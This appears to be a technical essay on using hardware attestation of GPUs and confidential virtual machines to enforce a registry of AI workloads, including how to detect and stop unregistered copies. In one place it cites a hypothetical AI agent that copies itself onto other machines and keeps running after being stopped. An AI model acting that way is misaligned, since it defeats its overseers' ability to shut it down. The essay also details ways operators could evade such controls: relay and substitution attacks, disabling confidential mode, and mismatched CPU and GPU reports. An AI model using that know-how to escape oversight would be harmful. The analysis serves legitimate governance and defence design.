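# Hardware attestation as a way to restrict AI accelerators to registered workloads

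## What attestation is and what registration would add

Remote attestation lets a computer prove to a distant party what firmware and software it has loaded. The proof depends on a secret key inside the hardware, so the distant party does not have to rely on what the machine's operator claims. A hospital's system might use attestation to withhold patient records from a computer in an unknown state. The same kind of proof could support a broader rule for AI, under which the processors that run AI would accept only software with a valid entry in a registry, so that someone could find every running AI system and stop it.

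Suppose a freight company uses an AI agent, a program that plans and acts with the help of a language model, to book shipments and pay carriers. The staff discover that it has been paying a fraudulent carrier, and they want to stop every running copy. They know of forty copies on the company's own servers, but not about the copy that a contractor started on a rented machine and forgot, or the helper agents that some of the forty launched to do parts of their work. If the staff switch off only the forty, the others will keep making payments. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar case among the risks that company directors have to manage, in which an agent copies itself onto other machines and the copies keep running after someone stops the original.

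Many organisations seem to lack an inventory of their AI agents. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. In the previous year, 82% had discovered AI agents they hadn't known about, although 68% were highly confident that they could see what was running. Token Security, which sells software for finding such agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. In other figures from the Cloud Security Alliance, 21% of organisations had a real-time inventory of their agents.

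The usual advice is to keep a registry. In guidance that the American agency CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, the Australian Signals Directorate and American, British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber agencies recommend that an organisation keep a trusted registry of AI agents, periodically compare it with the agents actually running, and deny access to any agent or cryptographic key not listed. The comparison assumes that the organisation can already see everything that is running, which the freight company cannot do. Denying access would keep the contractor's copy out of the company's systems, but the copy would go on running. If machines refused to start unlisted software, everything running on them would be in the registry.

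### What a registration would contain

Large AI models run on accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic of AI, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's TPUs. An accelerator is installed in a server, called the host, which has its own central processor and operating system and sends the accelerator work. The workload is the software, model and configuration that someone asks the machine to run. An AI agent often isn't itself a workload on an accelerator. An agent that handles freight, for example, may be a small program on an ordinary server that sends requests to a model running on accelerators elsewhere. A rule about accelerators would then require registration of the model service, and could affect the agent only by cutting off its access to the model.

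A registration is a signed, expiring record that names a workload, the party responsible for it and the hardware it may use. A machine can check a registration with two cryptographic tools, hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, any change gives a different one, and with a sound function nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. A few dozen bytes can therefore identify a model of several hundred gigabytes. A digital signature uses a pair of keys, one that the signer keeps private and one that the signer publishes. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed that exact text.

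With those tools, a registration that hardware could enforce needs at least five fields:

- The hash of the workload, for comparison with what the machine is about to run.
- The responsible party, meaning a person or company that someone can telephone, fine or order to stop.
- The permitted hardware, by device or by site. Without this field the contractor could copy a valid registration along with the software and use both anywhere.
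- An expiry date, so that permission lapses without anyone having to find the machine and withdraw it.
- The registry's signature over everything above, since otherwise anyone could write their own entry.

The freight company can use such a record to see where copies may run, but it needs information from the machines to know whether a copy is running there today.

Existing designs for agent registries collect different information, because people and other programs will read it. In *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), an agent must register before it reports anything else, and the sample message contains an identifier, a name, a version, a list of capabilities and the interval, between 1 and 300 seconds, at which the agent confirms that it is still running. The records in *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) hold the model, tools, owner and deployment path, and an agent enters the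 registry as a draft that must pass evaluations before others can discover it. The legal scholar Kevin Werbach, whose scheme Blycha and colleagues summarise, would add the agent's function, data access and degree of autonomy, with a surety bond at the highest tier. This information is useful, but a name and a version number do not prevent anyone from running different software under the same name.

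The European Union's AI Act already requires providers of certain high-risk systems to register them in a database before they put them on the market. Blycha and colleagues point out that registration does not restrict what a system does when it runs. Their own proposal ties each agent to an identified legal person and has other parties' systems refuse to deal with unregistered agents. This would enforce registration, but only when agents interact, so an unregistered agent that doesn't need another party's cooperation would escape it. They also concede that the registered share of agents falls as long as people keep deploying unregistered ones. Moving the check to the processor is an attempt to close that gap.

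### Secure boot and measured boot

A machine that checks its own software needs a part, called the root of trust, that is trustworthy before any software has run. It is usually a small piece of hardware with a secret key and some unchangeable code, and the manufacturer supplies a certificate for the key. Nothing beneath it can inspect it, so everyone else has to take the manufacturer's word that it is trustworthy.

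When a server starts, code in read-only memory loads the bootloader, a slightly larger program, which then loads the kernel, the core of the operating system. *Introduction to the Secure Boot Chain* describes secure boot as a process in which each component verifies the next before executing it. In practice, code without an acceptable signature does not run. In measured boot, each component computes a hash of the next, called a measurement, stores it in a protected place and then runs the next component whatever the hash is. According to *Boot Guard*, documentation from the firmware project Slim Bootloader, measured boot does not halt on an error because verification comes only after the whole system is up.

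The protected place is often a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip with registers that software can extend but cannot set at will. If a register holds the value r and the machine loads a component with measurement m, the new value is H(r ‖ m), where H is the hash function and ‖ denotes concatenation. If the register starts at zero, loading a bootloader with measurement b and then a kernel with measurement k leaves it at H(H(0 ‖ b) ‖ k). A malicious kernel cannot erase its own measurement, because the bootloader recorded it before the kernel ran, and no further extension will produce the value that a legitimate kernel would have left.

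Measured boot doesn't block software, so a server can load unapproved software and still work normally. *Remote Attestation* (Wisehart, 2026), a practitioner's account, gives two reasons to measure anyway. First, secure boot accepts anything with a valid signature, including a malicious driver that somebody managed to get signed, whereas measurements show which driver the machine loaded. Second, other parties can act on the measurements. The owner can encrypt the disk so that the security chip unlocks it only when the registers hold the expected values, or the organisation's network can refuse to issue a certificate to a machine with the wrong values. The machine still starts, but it is of little use without its data or its connections.

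Secure boot can refuse to run code, as a registration rule would require, but it decides based on who signed the code, and its checks usually stop too early. According to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, verification in current cloud offerings usually ends once the operating system has started. The workload runs above the operating system, so a server could pass every secure boot check and then load any model.

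### One attestation exchange

Remote attestation reports measurements of a machine's state to someone who can act on them. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines a common vocabulary for it. The Internet Engineering Task Force published the document as RFC 9334, with informational status. The attester is the machine whose state is in question, and the verifier checks its report. The relying party is whoever has to make a decision, such as whether to admit the machine to a network. The verifier relies on two other parties. An endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches for the attester's key and its ability to measure correctly, and a reference value provider supplies the measurements that approved components should have.

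Say that one of the freight company's servers needs a key to decrypt the agent's software. The exchange might go as follows.

1. The verifier sends the server a nonce, an unpredictable number that it has not used before.
2. A protected component in the server collects the measurements, adds the nonce and signs the whole report with its attestation key.
3. The verifier checks the signature, follows the chain of certificates back to the manufacturer and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent.
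4. The verifier compares the measurements with the reference values and issues a signed result.
5. The relying party, here the server that holds the decryption key, applies its own policy to the result and either hands over the key or does not.

The nonce prevents an operator from saving a good report on Monday, loading something else on Tuesday and sending Monday's report again. However, Birkholz and colleagues note that a nonce proves only that the signature is recent. The measurements inside may date from when the machine started, which could be months ago, and the machine's state can change immediately after it signs. Wisehart likewise says that this kind of attestation establishes a host's state at boot, and that other defences have to deal with everything later. Enforcing a rule about which AI workloads are running would require fresh reports at intervals, and the machine would have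 to measure what it loads after it starts.

A relying party in this architecture assumes by default that the attester is not compliant, so it gives nothing to a machine that sends no report. This works only if the relying party controls something the machine's operator wants. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the industry body that specifies the security chip, treats this as a requirement for attestation, because a verifier has no effect on security if nobody reads its reports.

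A failed comparison can also have an innocent cause. Every firmware update changes the measurements, so a verifier with an old list will reject a machine that its owner has just patched. The Trusted Computing Group worries about the cost of such errors in AI data centres, where one wrong signal can cause hardware worth millions to be rejected. A registry would have the same problem across the whole industry, since each legitimate change to a registered workload produces a new hash.

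### From protecting tenants to constraining operators

The strongest attestation on the market comes from confidential computing, a technology with a different purpose. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2022), an industry group, defines it as the protection of data in use by computing inside an attested trusted execution environment. This environment is a part of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine and its administrator. Data leaves it only in encrypted form, so an administrator who reads the server's memory finds ciphertext.

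Cloud providers increasingly offer confidential virtual machines. A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and one physical server can run many of them for different customers, or tenants. In a confidential one, the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with its own key and prevents the host's software from accessing that memory. AMD, Intel and Arm each have a design for this.

In *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, Bursell, who heads the consortium, explains the purpose of attestation with an example. He asks an acquaintance called Phil to run a workload inside a trusted execution environment, and Phil reports that he has done so. Bursell wanted the protected environment because he does not trust Phil, so Phil's report is worthless. Attestation lets Bursell rely on evidence from Phil's processor instead.

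A registration rule uses the same mechanism but changes who checks whom. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a governance use in which the AI developer is the attester and a regulator is the verifier. The developer could then prove, for instance, that a training run stayed under a limit on computation without handing over the model. But the developer may own both the accelerators and the model, and may want to hide something from the regulator.

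A tenant cares only about what happens inside the protected environment and can ignore the ordinary virtual machines running beside it on the same server. A registry cannot ignore them, because an operator can run an unregistered model in one while truthfully attesting to the registered model in the protected environment. Physical access also poses a different problem for a registry. Processor vendors exclude physical attacks from what they promise, and ANSSI tells tenants who fear such attacks to choose a provider they trust or use their own hardware, but a regulator cannot choose a different operator to regulate. An administrator can always shut down a confidential virtual machine, which is a nuisance to a tenant but harmless to a registry concerned with what the operator can start.

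Using attestation to constrain a machine's owner has some precedent. Birkholz and colleagues include among its uses protecting a valuable AI model in devices that a manufacturer ships to customers. The manufacturer releases the model, or the key to it, only to a device that passes attestation, so that even the customer cannot inspect the model. This works because the customer does not already have the model. An AI company that trained its own model and bought its own accelerators already has both, so withholding a key from it achieves little unless the hardware requires one.

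Whether attestation can enforce registration depends on what the device is, what it is running, and whether anyone can make it refuse to run something else. An answer to one of these questions is easy to mistake for an answer to another.

Today's products are best at identifying the device. NVIDIA's attestation, for example, proves that a GPU is genuine and runs authentic firmware. It is harder to verify the workload running on it. ANSSI finds that providers generally support checks on the processor well but checks on the code much less well, and warns that a valid report without a measurement of the code shows only that a genuine environment exists somewhere. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) similarly concludes that verified hardware is not enough for agents. In the scheme of *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), whoever loads a workload would declare whether it is training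 or inference (the use of a finished model) and where in memory the model sits, and the hardware would help to check the declaration. A cluster could still mix participating and non-participating chips.

Refusal is the least developed of the three. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) presents a design for accelerators that stop working without a valid licence, but leaves licences for particular models or approved workloads to future work.

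## What an accelerator can prove about itself

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation (including the H100 and H200) and kept it in the Blackwell generation (including the B200 and B300). The feature extends the protection of a confidential virtual machine to the GPU, which can produce a signed report of its identity, firmware and settings. Checking that report is called device attestation. A registry of AI workloads could use the same check to identify accelerators.

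Most of NVIDIA's confidential computing system is proprietary. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how it works on the H100 from patents, talks, white papers and experiments on the GPU's kernel driver. The driver is the part of the operating system that controls the GPU, and it is the only component with public source code. Some details remain uncertain. For example, NVIDIA's patents and a talk by its engineers differ on which security processor inside the GPU generates the attestation report. This matters little to someone checking the report, who has to trust both processors anyway.

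### From the fused key to the final comparison

Suppose the freight company rents a server with an H100 and runs its agent's model there in a confidential virtual machine. The cloud provider assigns the GPU to that virtual machine, and a program inside the virtual machine acts as the verifier.

The GPU's identity comes from a secret key that NVIDIA burns into fuses on the chip during manufacture. Each GPU has a different key, and nobody can change it afterwards. When the GPU starts, unchangeable boot code loads and authenticates the first piece of firmware. The GPU then measures certain security fuses and derives a second key pair, the attestation key, from the measurements. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, which signs the attestation reports.

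The verifier begins with a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies the lowest two, which are the attestation certificate, containing the public key for checking reports, and the device identity certificate, which identifies the individual GPU. The driver supplies the three above them, which are a provisioner certificate, a model certificate and NVIDIA's root certificate. A malicious driver could supply a false root with a consistent chain beneath it, so the verifier replaces the root it receives with its own copy. It then checks the signatures up the chain and queries an NVIDIA online service for revoked certificates. Without that query, a GPU with a stolen key would still pass, because its old signatures remain mathematically valid.

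If the certificate chain is valid, the verifier sends a nonce and requests the report. The report contains 64 measurement records, each with the hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration. A separate block identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the start-up firmware stored on the card. The verifier checks the report's signature against the attestation certificate.

The verifier uses the version information to download two manifests of reference values from NVIDIA, one for the VBIOS and one for the driver. Each manifest has its own signature and certificate chain, which the verifier checks in the same way. It then compares the measurements in the report with the allowed values in the manifests. According to Gu and colleagues, if even one measurement doesn't match, the verifier concludes that the GPU is not in an expected state.

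Hardware repairs, like firmware updates, can cause an innocent mismatch. Some Hopper GPUs can repair themselves by permanently disabling a faulty memory channel, which involves setting a fuse. NVIDIA warns that this changes the measurements, and that driver versions before 550.127.05 don't recognise the change as legitimate. A GPU with one of these older drivers could therefore fail attestation after a successful repair.

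NVIDIA certifies the accelerator's identity, keeps the list of revoked certificates and publishes the reference values. It also runs a remote service that does the whole comparison against those values. A public registry could run its own verifier but would still depend on NVIDIA for the information the verifier needs.

### What the measurements leave out

The GPU's measurements cover the VBIOS, the fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU. Gu and colleagues say the report also contains the current security settings. An outsider cannot easily be more precise, because the GPU manifests give the records generic numbered names. NVIDIA is clearer about its ConnectX-8 network cards. Its *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* has a table explaining each measurement.

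The "driver" manifest has a misleading name. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reported that attestation still passed after they compiled and loaded a modified kernel driver. The reply explained that the manifest covers firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and that "NVIDIA Attestation does not check the kernel driver directly." The kernel driver runs on the CPU, inside the virtual machine, so any proof about it has to come from the CPU side.

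NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the 31 fields that the current version of a verifier's result can contain for each GPU. None of them identifies a program or an AI model. Many concern the certificates and manifests. Others give the hardware model, a unique identifier and the firmware versions, or record whether the nonce and the measurements matched and whether secure boot and debugging facilities were on.

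Two H100s with the same firmware would both pass attestation with identical measurements, even if one were running the freight company's registered model and the other the contractor's forgotten copy. The results would differ in the GPU's identifier, the nonce and similar details, but the company couldn't use these to tell which copy was the forgotten one. Of the fields in a registration, the GPU's report helps verify only the permitted hardware. It can confirm a particular device but not a site, since the result doesn't include a location.

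Repeating the check more often would not help much. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the hardware prevents anyone from modifying the GPU's firmware between loading and the next reset. A check at start-up therefore stays informative about the firmware until that reset. But the GPU could run a hundred different models in that time, and the measurements in its reports would stay the same.

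### The READY state

When a GPU is in confidential mode, its driver accepts no workloads until someone sets a "GPU-Ready" bit, according to release notes for NVIDIA's confidential computing software (NVIDIA, 2025). Passing attestation does not set the bit automatically, according to the documentation for NVIDIA's attestation software. The user or the control plane, which is the software that manages a group of servers, has to set it. An administrator can do this with one command, which Google Cloud tells its customers to run after each reboot.

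A registration rule needs this kind of gate, in which the GPU does no work until somebody decides to let it start. At present, whoever administers the virtual machine makes that decision. This makes sense when the administrator is a tenant deciding whether to trust a rented GPU with secrets, but it would let an AI company that a registry is supposed to restrain give itself permission.

Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a set-up in which programs can run only after attestation succeeds. According to the release notes, however, users can set the ready bit manually, so the order seems to depend on users following the procedure. Even an AI company that follows it could attest its GPU, set it to ready and then load an unregistered model, because the attestation report contains nothing about the model.

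NVIDIA could change its driver so that the ready command worked only with a registry's signature on the model's hash, but an operator could remove that check. The driver's source code is public and the GPU doesn't measure the driver, so the operator could compile a version without it. To prevent this, the GPU's firmware would have to make the same check, and NVIDIA's documents describe the driver as the component that refuses work before the ready command.

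The operator can also escape the restriction more easily by turning confidential mode off. Gu and colleagues assume that anyone with access to the host can freely change this setting, which takes effect when the GPU next resets. The ready state is required only in confidential mode, so after the reset the GPU accepts programs without it. A tenant would notice that the GPU no longer passed verification as a confidential one and could withhold the data, but a registry would notice only if it already knew about that GPU and expected it to report. NVIDIA's attestation software also works on GPUs outside confidential mode, so the registry could still ask for proof of identity, but it couldn't rely on the ready state to keep programs from running.

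Some legitimate work would also conflict with a rule that every GPU must attest. Engineers who tune AI software need the GPU's performance counters, which full confidential mode disables because they could leak information about the workload. The counters work in NVIDIA's developer-tools mode, but there the ready bit is on from the start and attestation fails. A registry would therefore have to exempt these machines or make tuning much harder.

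NVIDIA also did not design the gate for withdrawing permission later. In an operations guide, NVIDIA (2025) tells users not to disable the ready state after attestation, because the driver then fails to load and users can recover only by resetting the entire virtual machine. Disabling the ready state might be acceptable as an emergency stop, but the same administrator controls it.

### How the GPU joins a confidential virtual machine

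A confidential virtual machine's protection originally ended at the central processor and its encrypted memory. The PCIe bus connects the processor to the GPU, and the server's owner could record the traffic on it. To extend the protection to the GPU, the driver inside the virtual machine and the GPU's firmware carry out a Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which lets them calculate the same secret even if somebody reads every message between them. They then derive separate keys from that secret for different kinds of traffic. Gu and colleagues' list for the H100 totals 44 keys.

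The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so data goes through a bounce buffer, an area of memory that both can reach. When the freight company's program sends a model to the GPU, the GPU driver encrypts it and places it in the buffer, and the GPU copies it into its own protected memory and decrypts it. Results return the same way. Both sides also count the messages, so an old message that an attacker resends will fail to decrypt.

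A firewall on the GPU blocks most other access from the host. Gu and colleagues tested it by reading the entire 16-megabyte range of control registers on two H100s. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the fields returned nonzero values, compared with 0.02% (1,042 fields) in confidential mode. The researchers asked NVIDIA why those 1,042 fields remained visible. They also found unencrypted message headers in the bounce buffer, and timing differences between large and small transfers. These leaks don't reveal the data itself, but an attacker might use them to infer something about the GPU's activity.

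The link between one GPU and one virtual machine is the useful part for a registry. According to NVIDIA's operations guide, the GPU won't start a new session of this kind until a reset has wiped it. If other evidence established what the virtual machine was running, the registry could connect that evidence to the GPU. Intel describes a composite attestation service like this, in which Intel checks the processor's side and NVIDIA checks the GPU's.

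The encrypted channel will carry any program, registered or not, and it makes outside observation harder. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that remote management tools, which can normally read a GPU's performance counters, get only basic information about the card's health in confidential mode. A regulator would therefore have less data for judging whether a machine was training a model.

### Hopper, Blackwell and whole racks

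Large models rarely fit on one GPU. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 400 gigabytes, five times the memory of each H100 that Gu and colleagues tested. Any attestation scheme for such models has to cover several GPUs working together.

Early releases of confidential computing on Hopper allowed only one GPU in each confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA later added a mode called Protected PCIe, which assigns eight Hopper GPUs and the four switches that connect them to one virtual machine. This mode still encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs, but not traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. Blackwell GPUs have dedicated circuits for encrypting NVLink traffic. According to a reply in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, these circuits work at close to the full speed of the link.

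| Mode | GPUs in one confidential virtual machine | Processor to GPU | GPU to GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single GPU | 1 | Encrypted, through a bounce buffer | Not applicable |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | 8 | Encrypted, through a bounce buffer | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell, single GPU | 1 | Encrypted, through a bounce buffer or by direct access | Not applicable |
| Blackwell, multiple GPUs | Up to 8 | Encrypted, through a bounce buffer or by direct access | Encrypted |

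With direct access, the GPU reads and writes the virtual machine's private memory without a bounce buffer. This relies on two standards: TDISP, which lets a virtual machine admit a device into its protected environment once it trusts the device, and IDE, which encrypts the PCIe connection in hardware. Skipping the extra copy makes transfers faster, but the processor, firmware and driver must all support direct access. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur still described it as a future option.

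Accounts of the multi-GPU modes go out of date quickly. NVIDIA's release notes from August 2025 limited Blackwell to one GPU per virtual machine and called the limit temporary. In 2026, NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for the first general release of its confidential containers design listed multi-GPU configurations for the B200, and the *Release Notes* for version 1.1.0 added the B300. A user in the NVLink thread also confirmed running eight-GPU B200 systems with full encryption.

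In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) report that multi-GPU support was unavailable on their H100 test machine. This is accurate for that machine, whose firmware was older than the minimum NVIDIA lists for Protected PCIe, but it doesn't describe what NVIDIA now supports.

According to NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, all the GPUs on a host must currently be in confidential mode, which might help a registry. An operator who kept to the supported designs could not run an unregistered model on an ordinary GPU beside the attested ones. But an unsupported mix of confidential and ordinary GPUs may still work, and one GPU's attestation result doesn't show what mode the other GPUs on the host are in.

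NVIDIA says its newer Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 central processors, extends confidential computing beyond a single server to the whole rack. In the abstract of a June 2026 conference talk, NVIDIA's Nertney and Gilson (2026) also mention a solution for several machines at once, and say it is a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one trusted system. One difficulty they list is tying separate components together firmly enough to prevent relay and substitution attacks.

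In a relay attack, a machine that would fail attestation forwards the verifier's challenge to a genuine machine and returns that machine's answer. The nonce does not prevent this, because the answer is new. Substitution can be as simple as attesting one GPU and running the work on another. The risk grows with the number of components, because the verifier has to confirm that they all belong to the system it is checking.

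Large training runs use many racks. If a developer trained a model on 8,000 B200s in servers of eight, a registry would need to collect attestation results from 1,000 servers. Each set of results could show that the GPUs in one server were genuine and correctly configured. The registry would also need evidence that all the servers were working on the same registered job and that no other machines had joined them.

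There is also a practical obstacle to connecting so many servers. NVIDIA's operations guide from late 2025 lists GPUDirect RDMA as unsupported in confidential mode. Large clusters use this technique to exchange data quickly, because it lets network cards move data to and from GPU memory without going through the host's memory.

### What the protection costs in speed

Encryption and the extra copying take time, and a large slowdown would give operators a good reason to resist any rule that kept confidential mode on. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* gives the company's own 2026 measurements for the B300, which NVIDIA summarises as up to 98% of normal performance.

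The test used Qwen 3.5, a language model with 397 billion parameters at 8-bit precision, running on an HGX B300 server with an Intel processor. NVIDIA ran the model in a virtual machine with confidential computing off, then on, and kept everything else the same between the two. It repeated this comparison with 4 to 256 simultaneous requests. Each request had a prompt of 1,024 or 8,192 tokens (small pieces of text), and the model produced 1,024 tokens in response.

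Output per GPU fell by 2.0% to 7.5% with the shorter prompts and by 1.0% to 3.6% with the longer ones. The average loss over all fourteen combinations is about 4%, and only two lost 2% or less, so the 98% in the headline is close to the best case. A 4% loss is still modest. A company running similar work on 100,000 such GPUs would lose the output of roughly 4,000 of them.

Most of the performance loss in inference tends to come from a delay added each time the processor sends work to the GPU, so many small pieces of work slow inference more than a few large ones. NVIDIA's test included changes to the software that serves the model, some of which reduce this delay or let copying overlap with computation. An operator with older software might see a larger loss. NVIDIA also lists among its measurements the time until the first token, which is the delay chatbot users would notice most, but the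 published table omits it.

The B300 test covers inference only. Training across many servers involves far more communication between machines, so the lack of GPUDirect RDMA in confidential mode could slow it considerably. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, NVIDIA also promises near-native performance for the Vera Rubin rack, but performance on one rack is weak evidence of how much confidential mode would slow a training run across hundreds.

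## Proving which workload is running

Workload attestation proves which program or model a machine is running. A GPU cannot provide this proof alone, because its report covers only its own identity, firmware and settings. The software that picks a model, reads it from disk and sends it to the GPU runs on the host's CPU, so most of the proof has to come from there. *C8s* (2026), a design for clusters of confidential virtual machines, therefore anchors attestation in the CPU and adds the GPU's evidence to a combined report.

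### What the host measures

Intel's TDX technology gives each confidential virtual machine five measurement registers. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents*, the first, MRTD, holds a measurement of the virtual firmware, taken while the processor builds the virtual machine. The other four, RTMR0 to RTMR3, work like the registers of a security chip. RTMR0 covers the firmware's configuration, RTMR1 the bootloader, and RTMR2 the kernel and its command line. RTMR3 is for measurements added by software inside the virtual machine, so measurements of an AI program and its model would normally go there. If no software adds them, the attestation report identifies the operating system but not the AI program or model.

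AMD's version has one hardware register for the launch measurement. On Google Cloud, this measurement covers the virtual firmware and the starting state of each virtual processor, while kernel measurements are stored in a virtual security chip attested by software. *Arca* (2026) describes an AMD set-up whose launch measurement includes the bootloader and kernel. A registry would therefore need to know how each provider builds its virtual machines to interpret the same field in reports from different providers.

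Extending measurement from the kernel to the model requires hashing files as they load. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can do this, and Intel's *Runtime Integrity Measurement and Attestation in a Trust Domain* explains how to make it extend a TDX register. IMA can also compare a file's hash with a stored one and deny access if they differ. What IMA measures depends on its policy. One built-in policy measures every program that runs, but only those data files that the root user opens. Under that policy, an AI server running as an ordinary user could open a weights file without changing the register.

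The value in RTMR3 is also only as reliable as the software that wrote it. Linux kernel documentation describes an interface, dated to version 6.16, through which programs inside the virtual machine can extend these registers. An administrator logged in to the virtual machine could add the hash of a registered model and then load a different one. To prevent this, the boot image must include a start-up program that does the hashing itself, and must not let anyone log in and interfere. A verifier that recognises the boot image can then rely on the hash that the start-up program recorded.

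### Joining the CPU's report to the GPU's

Composite attestation checks the reports from a host's CPU and accelerators together. Intel offers it through an online service, Intel Trust Authority (Intel, 2026).

1. A client program collects a signed report from the CPU and, through the GPU driver, evidence from up to eight GPUs.
2. Intel's service verifies the CPU's report and forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service.
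3. NVIDIA returns a signed result. Intel checks the signature and puts the result, together with its own findings, into one signed token.
4. The relying party applies its policy to the token. It might require, for example, that every GPU passed and that RTMR3 holds a particular value.

If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel issues no token, so a registry that required a token at every start would block new work during an outage. A local GPU verifier, which Intel also supports, would reduce but not end this dependence on NVIDIA. The sample token in Intel's documentation is valid for 300 seconds. It marks the CPU platform as out of date and lists six security advisories, so the relying party has to decide whether to accept an unpatched machine even when the token is properly signed. RTMR3 in the sample is all zeros, which means no application has been recorded there.

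Two valid reports can also come from two different machines. Suppose an operator runs a registered server in a confidential virtual machine on machine A and an unregistered model on the GPUs of machine B. The operator sends A's CPU report and B's GPU reports to the registry. Every signature is genuine and every measurement is correct, so the registry records B's GPUs as running the registered workload. A shared nonce doesn't prevent this, because the operator can pass it to both machines.

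The defence is to bind together the CPU report, the GPU report, the verifier's challenge and a key for the session that follows. A CPU report has a small field that software in the virtual machine fills in and the processor signs. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, describes it as data that the virtual machine chooses to commit to. In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) present Omega, a research system for running AI agents, which uses this field to commit to the user's nonce, a hash of the GPU's report and a hash of a fresh public key. The nonce shows that the CPU report is new, and the GPU hash fixes which GPU report belongs with it. The public key lets the user encrypt later requests so that only the attested virtual machine can read them. Without this key, an operator could attest the registered server and then send the user's requests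 to another one.

Patidar, Bindra and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, apply the same idea to a commercial network that rents out anonymous owners' machines. They nest NVIDIA's report inside the CPU's and repeat the check with a new nonce about every 72 minutes. The expected CPU measurement covers the boot chain but not the jobs that customers then choose to run. This suits a rental business, but it would not let a registry identify the jobs.

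A hash of the GPU's report doesn't by itself prove that the GPU is attached, since software in the virtual machine could have obtained the report elsewhere. The measured software has to accept only a report from the GPU at the other end of its own encrypted session. Proof about the GPU therefore depends on proof about the software on the host.

Intel's sample token has separate nonces for the CPU and the GPUs, and no field states that they belong together. The client may well link them in some other way, but someone who reads only the token cannot tell. Engineers from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA have drafted a common format with an optional field for this, which can be true, false or unknown. The draft, *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), assumes that the set of GPUs stays fixed after deployment, so adding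 one would require a new attestation. It also assumes that GPUs don't share confidential data over NVLink. GPUs normally do share such data when a large model is split across eight of them, so the draft's assumptions would have to change before it could cover such a model.

### One registered server from start to finish

Suppose the freight company registers its inference server, the program that runs its model and answers requests. The registration contains an image hash *I*, for the container that holds the server and its libraries, and a weights hash *W*, for the model. It also lists the identifiers of eight GPUs, the responsible party and an expiry date. The registry separately approves a boot image with the kernel, the GPU driver and the start-up program. The driver and start-up program are on a read-only disk whose hash is included in the kernel's command line, so RTMR2 covers them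 as well.

When the machine starts, the start-up program hashes the container and extends RTMR3 with the result. It does the same with the weights and only then launches the server. RTMR3 begins at zero, so it should end at H(H(0 ‖ *I*) ‖ *W*), which the registry can calculate in advance. The program then collects the GPU reports, creates a key pair, and puts a hash of the nonce, the GPU reports and the public key into the CPU report. The verifier makes these comparisons:

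| Evidence | What the verifier compares it with | What a mismatch could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on the CPU report | Intel's certificates | The report didn't come from a genuine processor |
| MRTD and RTMR0 to RTMR2 | Reference values for the approved boot image | Someone altered the firmware, kernel, driver or start-up program |
| RTMR3 | H(H(0 ‖ *I*) ‖ *W*), from the registration | The server software or the model is different |
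| Custom field in the CPU report | Hash of the nonce, GPU reports and public key | The report is old, or the GPU reports don't belong to it |
| GPU reports | NVIDIA's reference values and the registered identifiers | A GPU has the wrong firmware or isn't on the registration |
| Registration | The registry's signature and today's date | The entry is forged or has expired |

If everything matches and the hardware's own guarantees hold, the registered server started with the registered weights on those eight GPUs. In Omega's tests, attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds. The system can reuse most of this work for later requests.

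### Changing one thing at a time

If the company patches a library in the container, *I* changes, RTMR3 changes with it, and the server fails the check until the registry accepts a new entry. The registry may want this because a "patch" could contain anything, but a slow registry would encourage operators to put off security updates. The registry could avoid the delay by registering the key that signs the software instead of each version's hash. One register in Google Cloud's virtual security chip already works this way, with the same value for two different images if they share the same signing keys and secure boot settings. The registry would then be trusting whoever holds the key to sign only what the registration describes.

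If the company fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on its own data, *W* changes. It should, because fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training. But the hash doesn't show how much the model has changed, since one extra training step and a completely different model both produce an unrelated string. LoRA, a common kind of fine-tuning, however, leaves the original weights alone and adds a small file of adjustments. *W* then stays the same, so the start-up program has to measure the extra file too, as Omega does.

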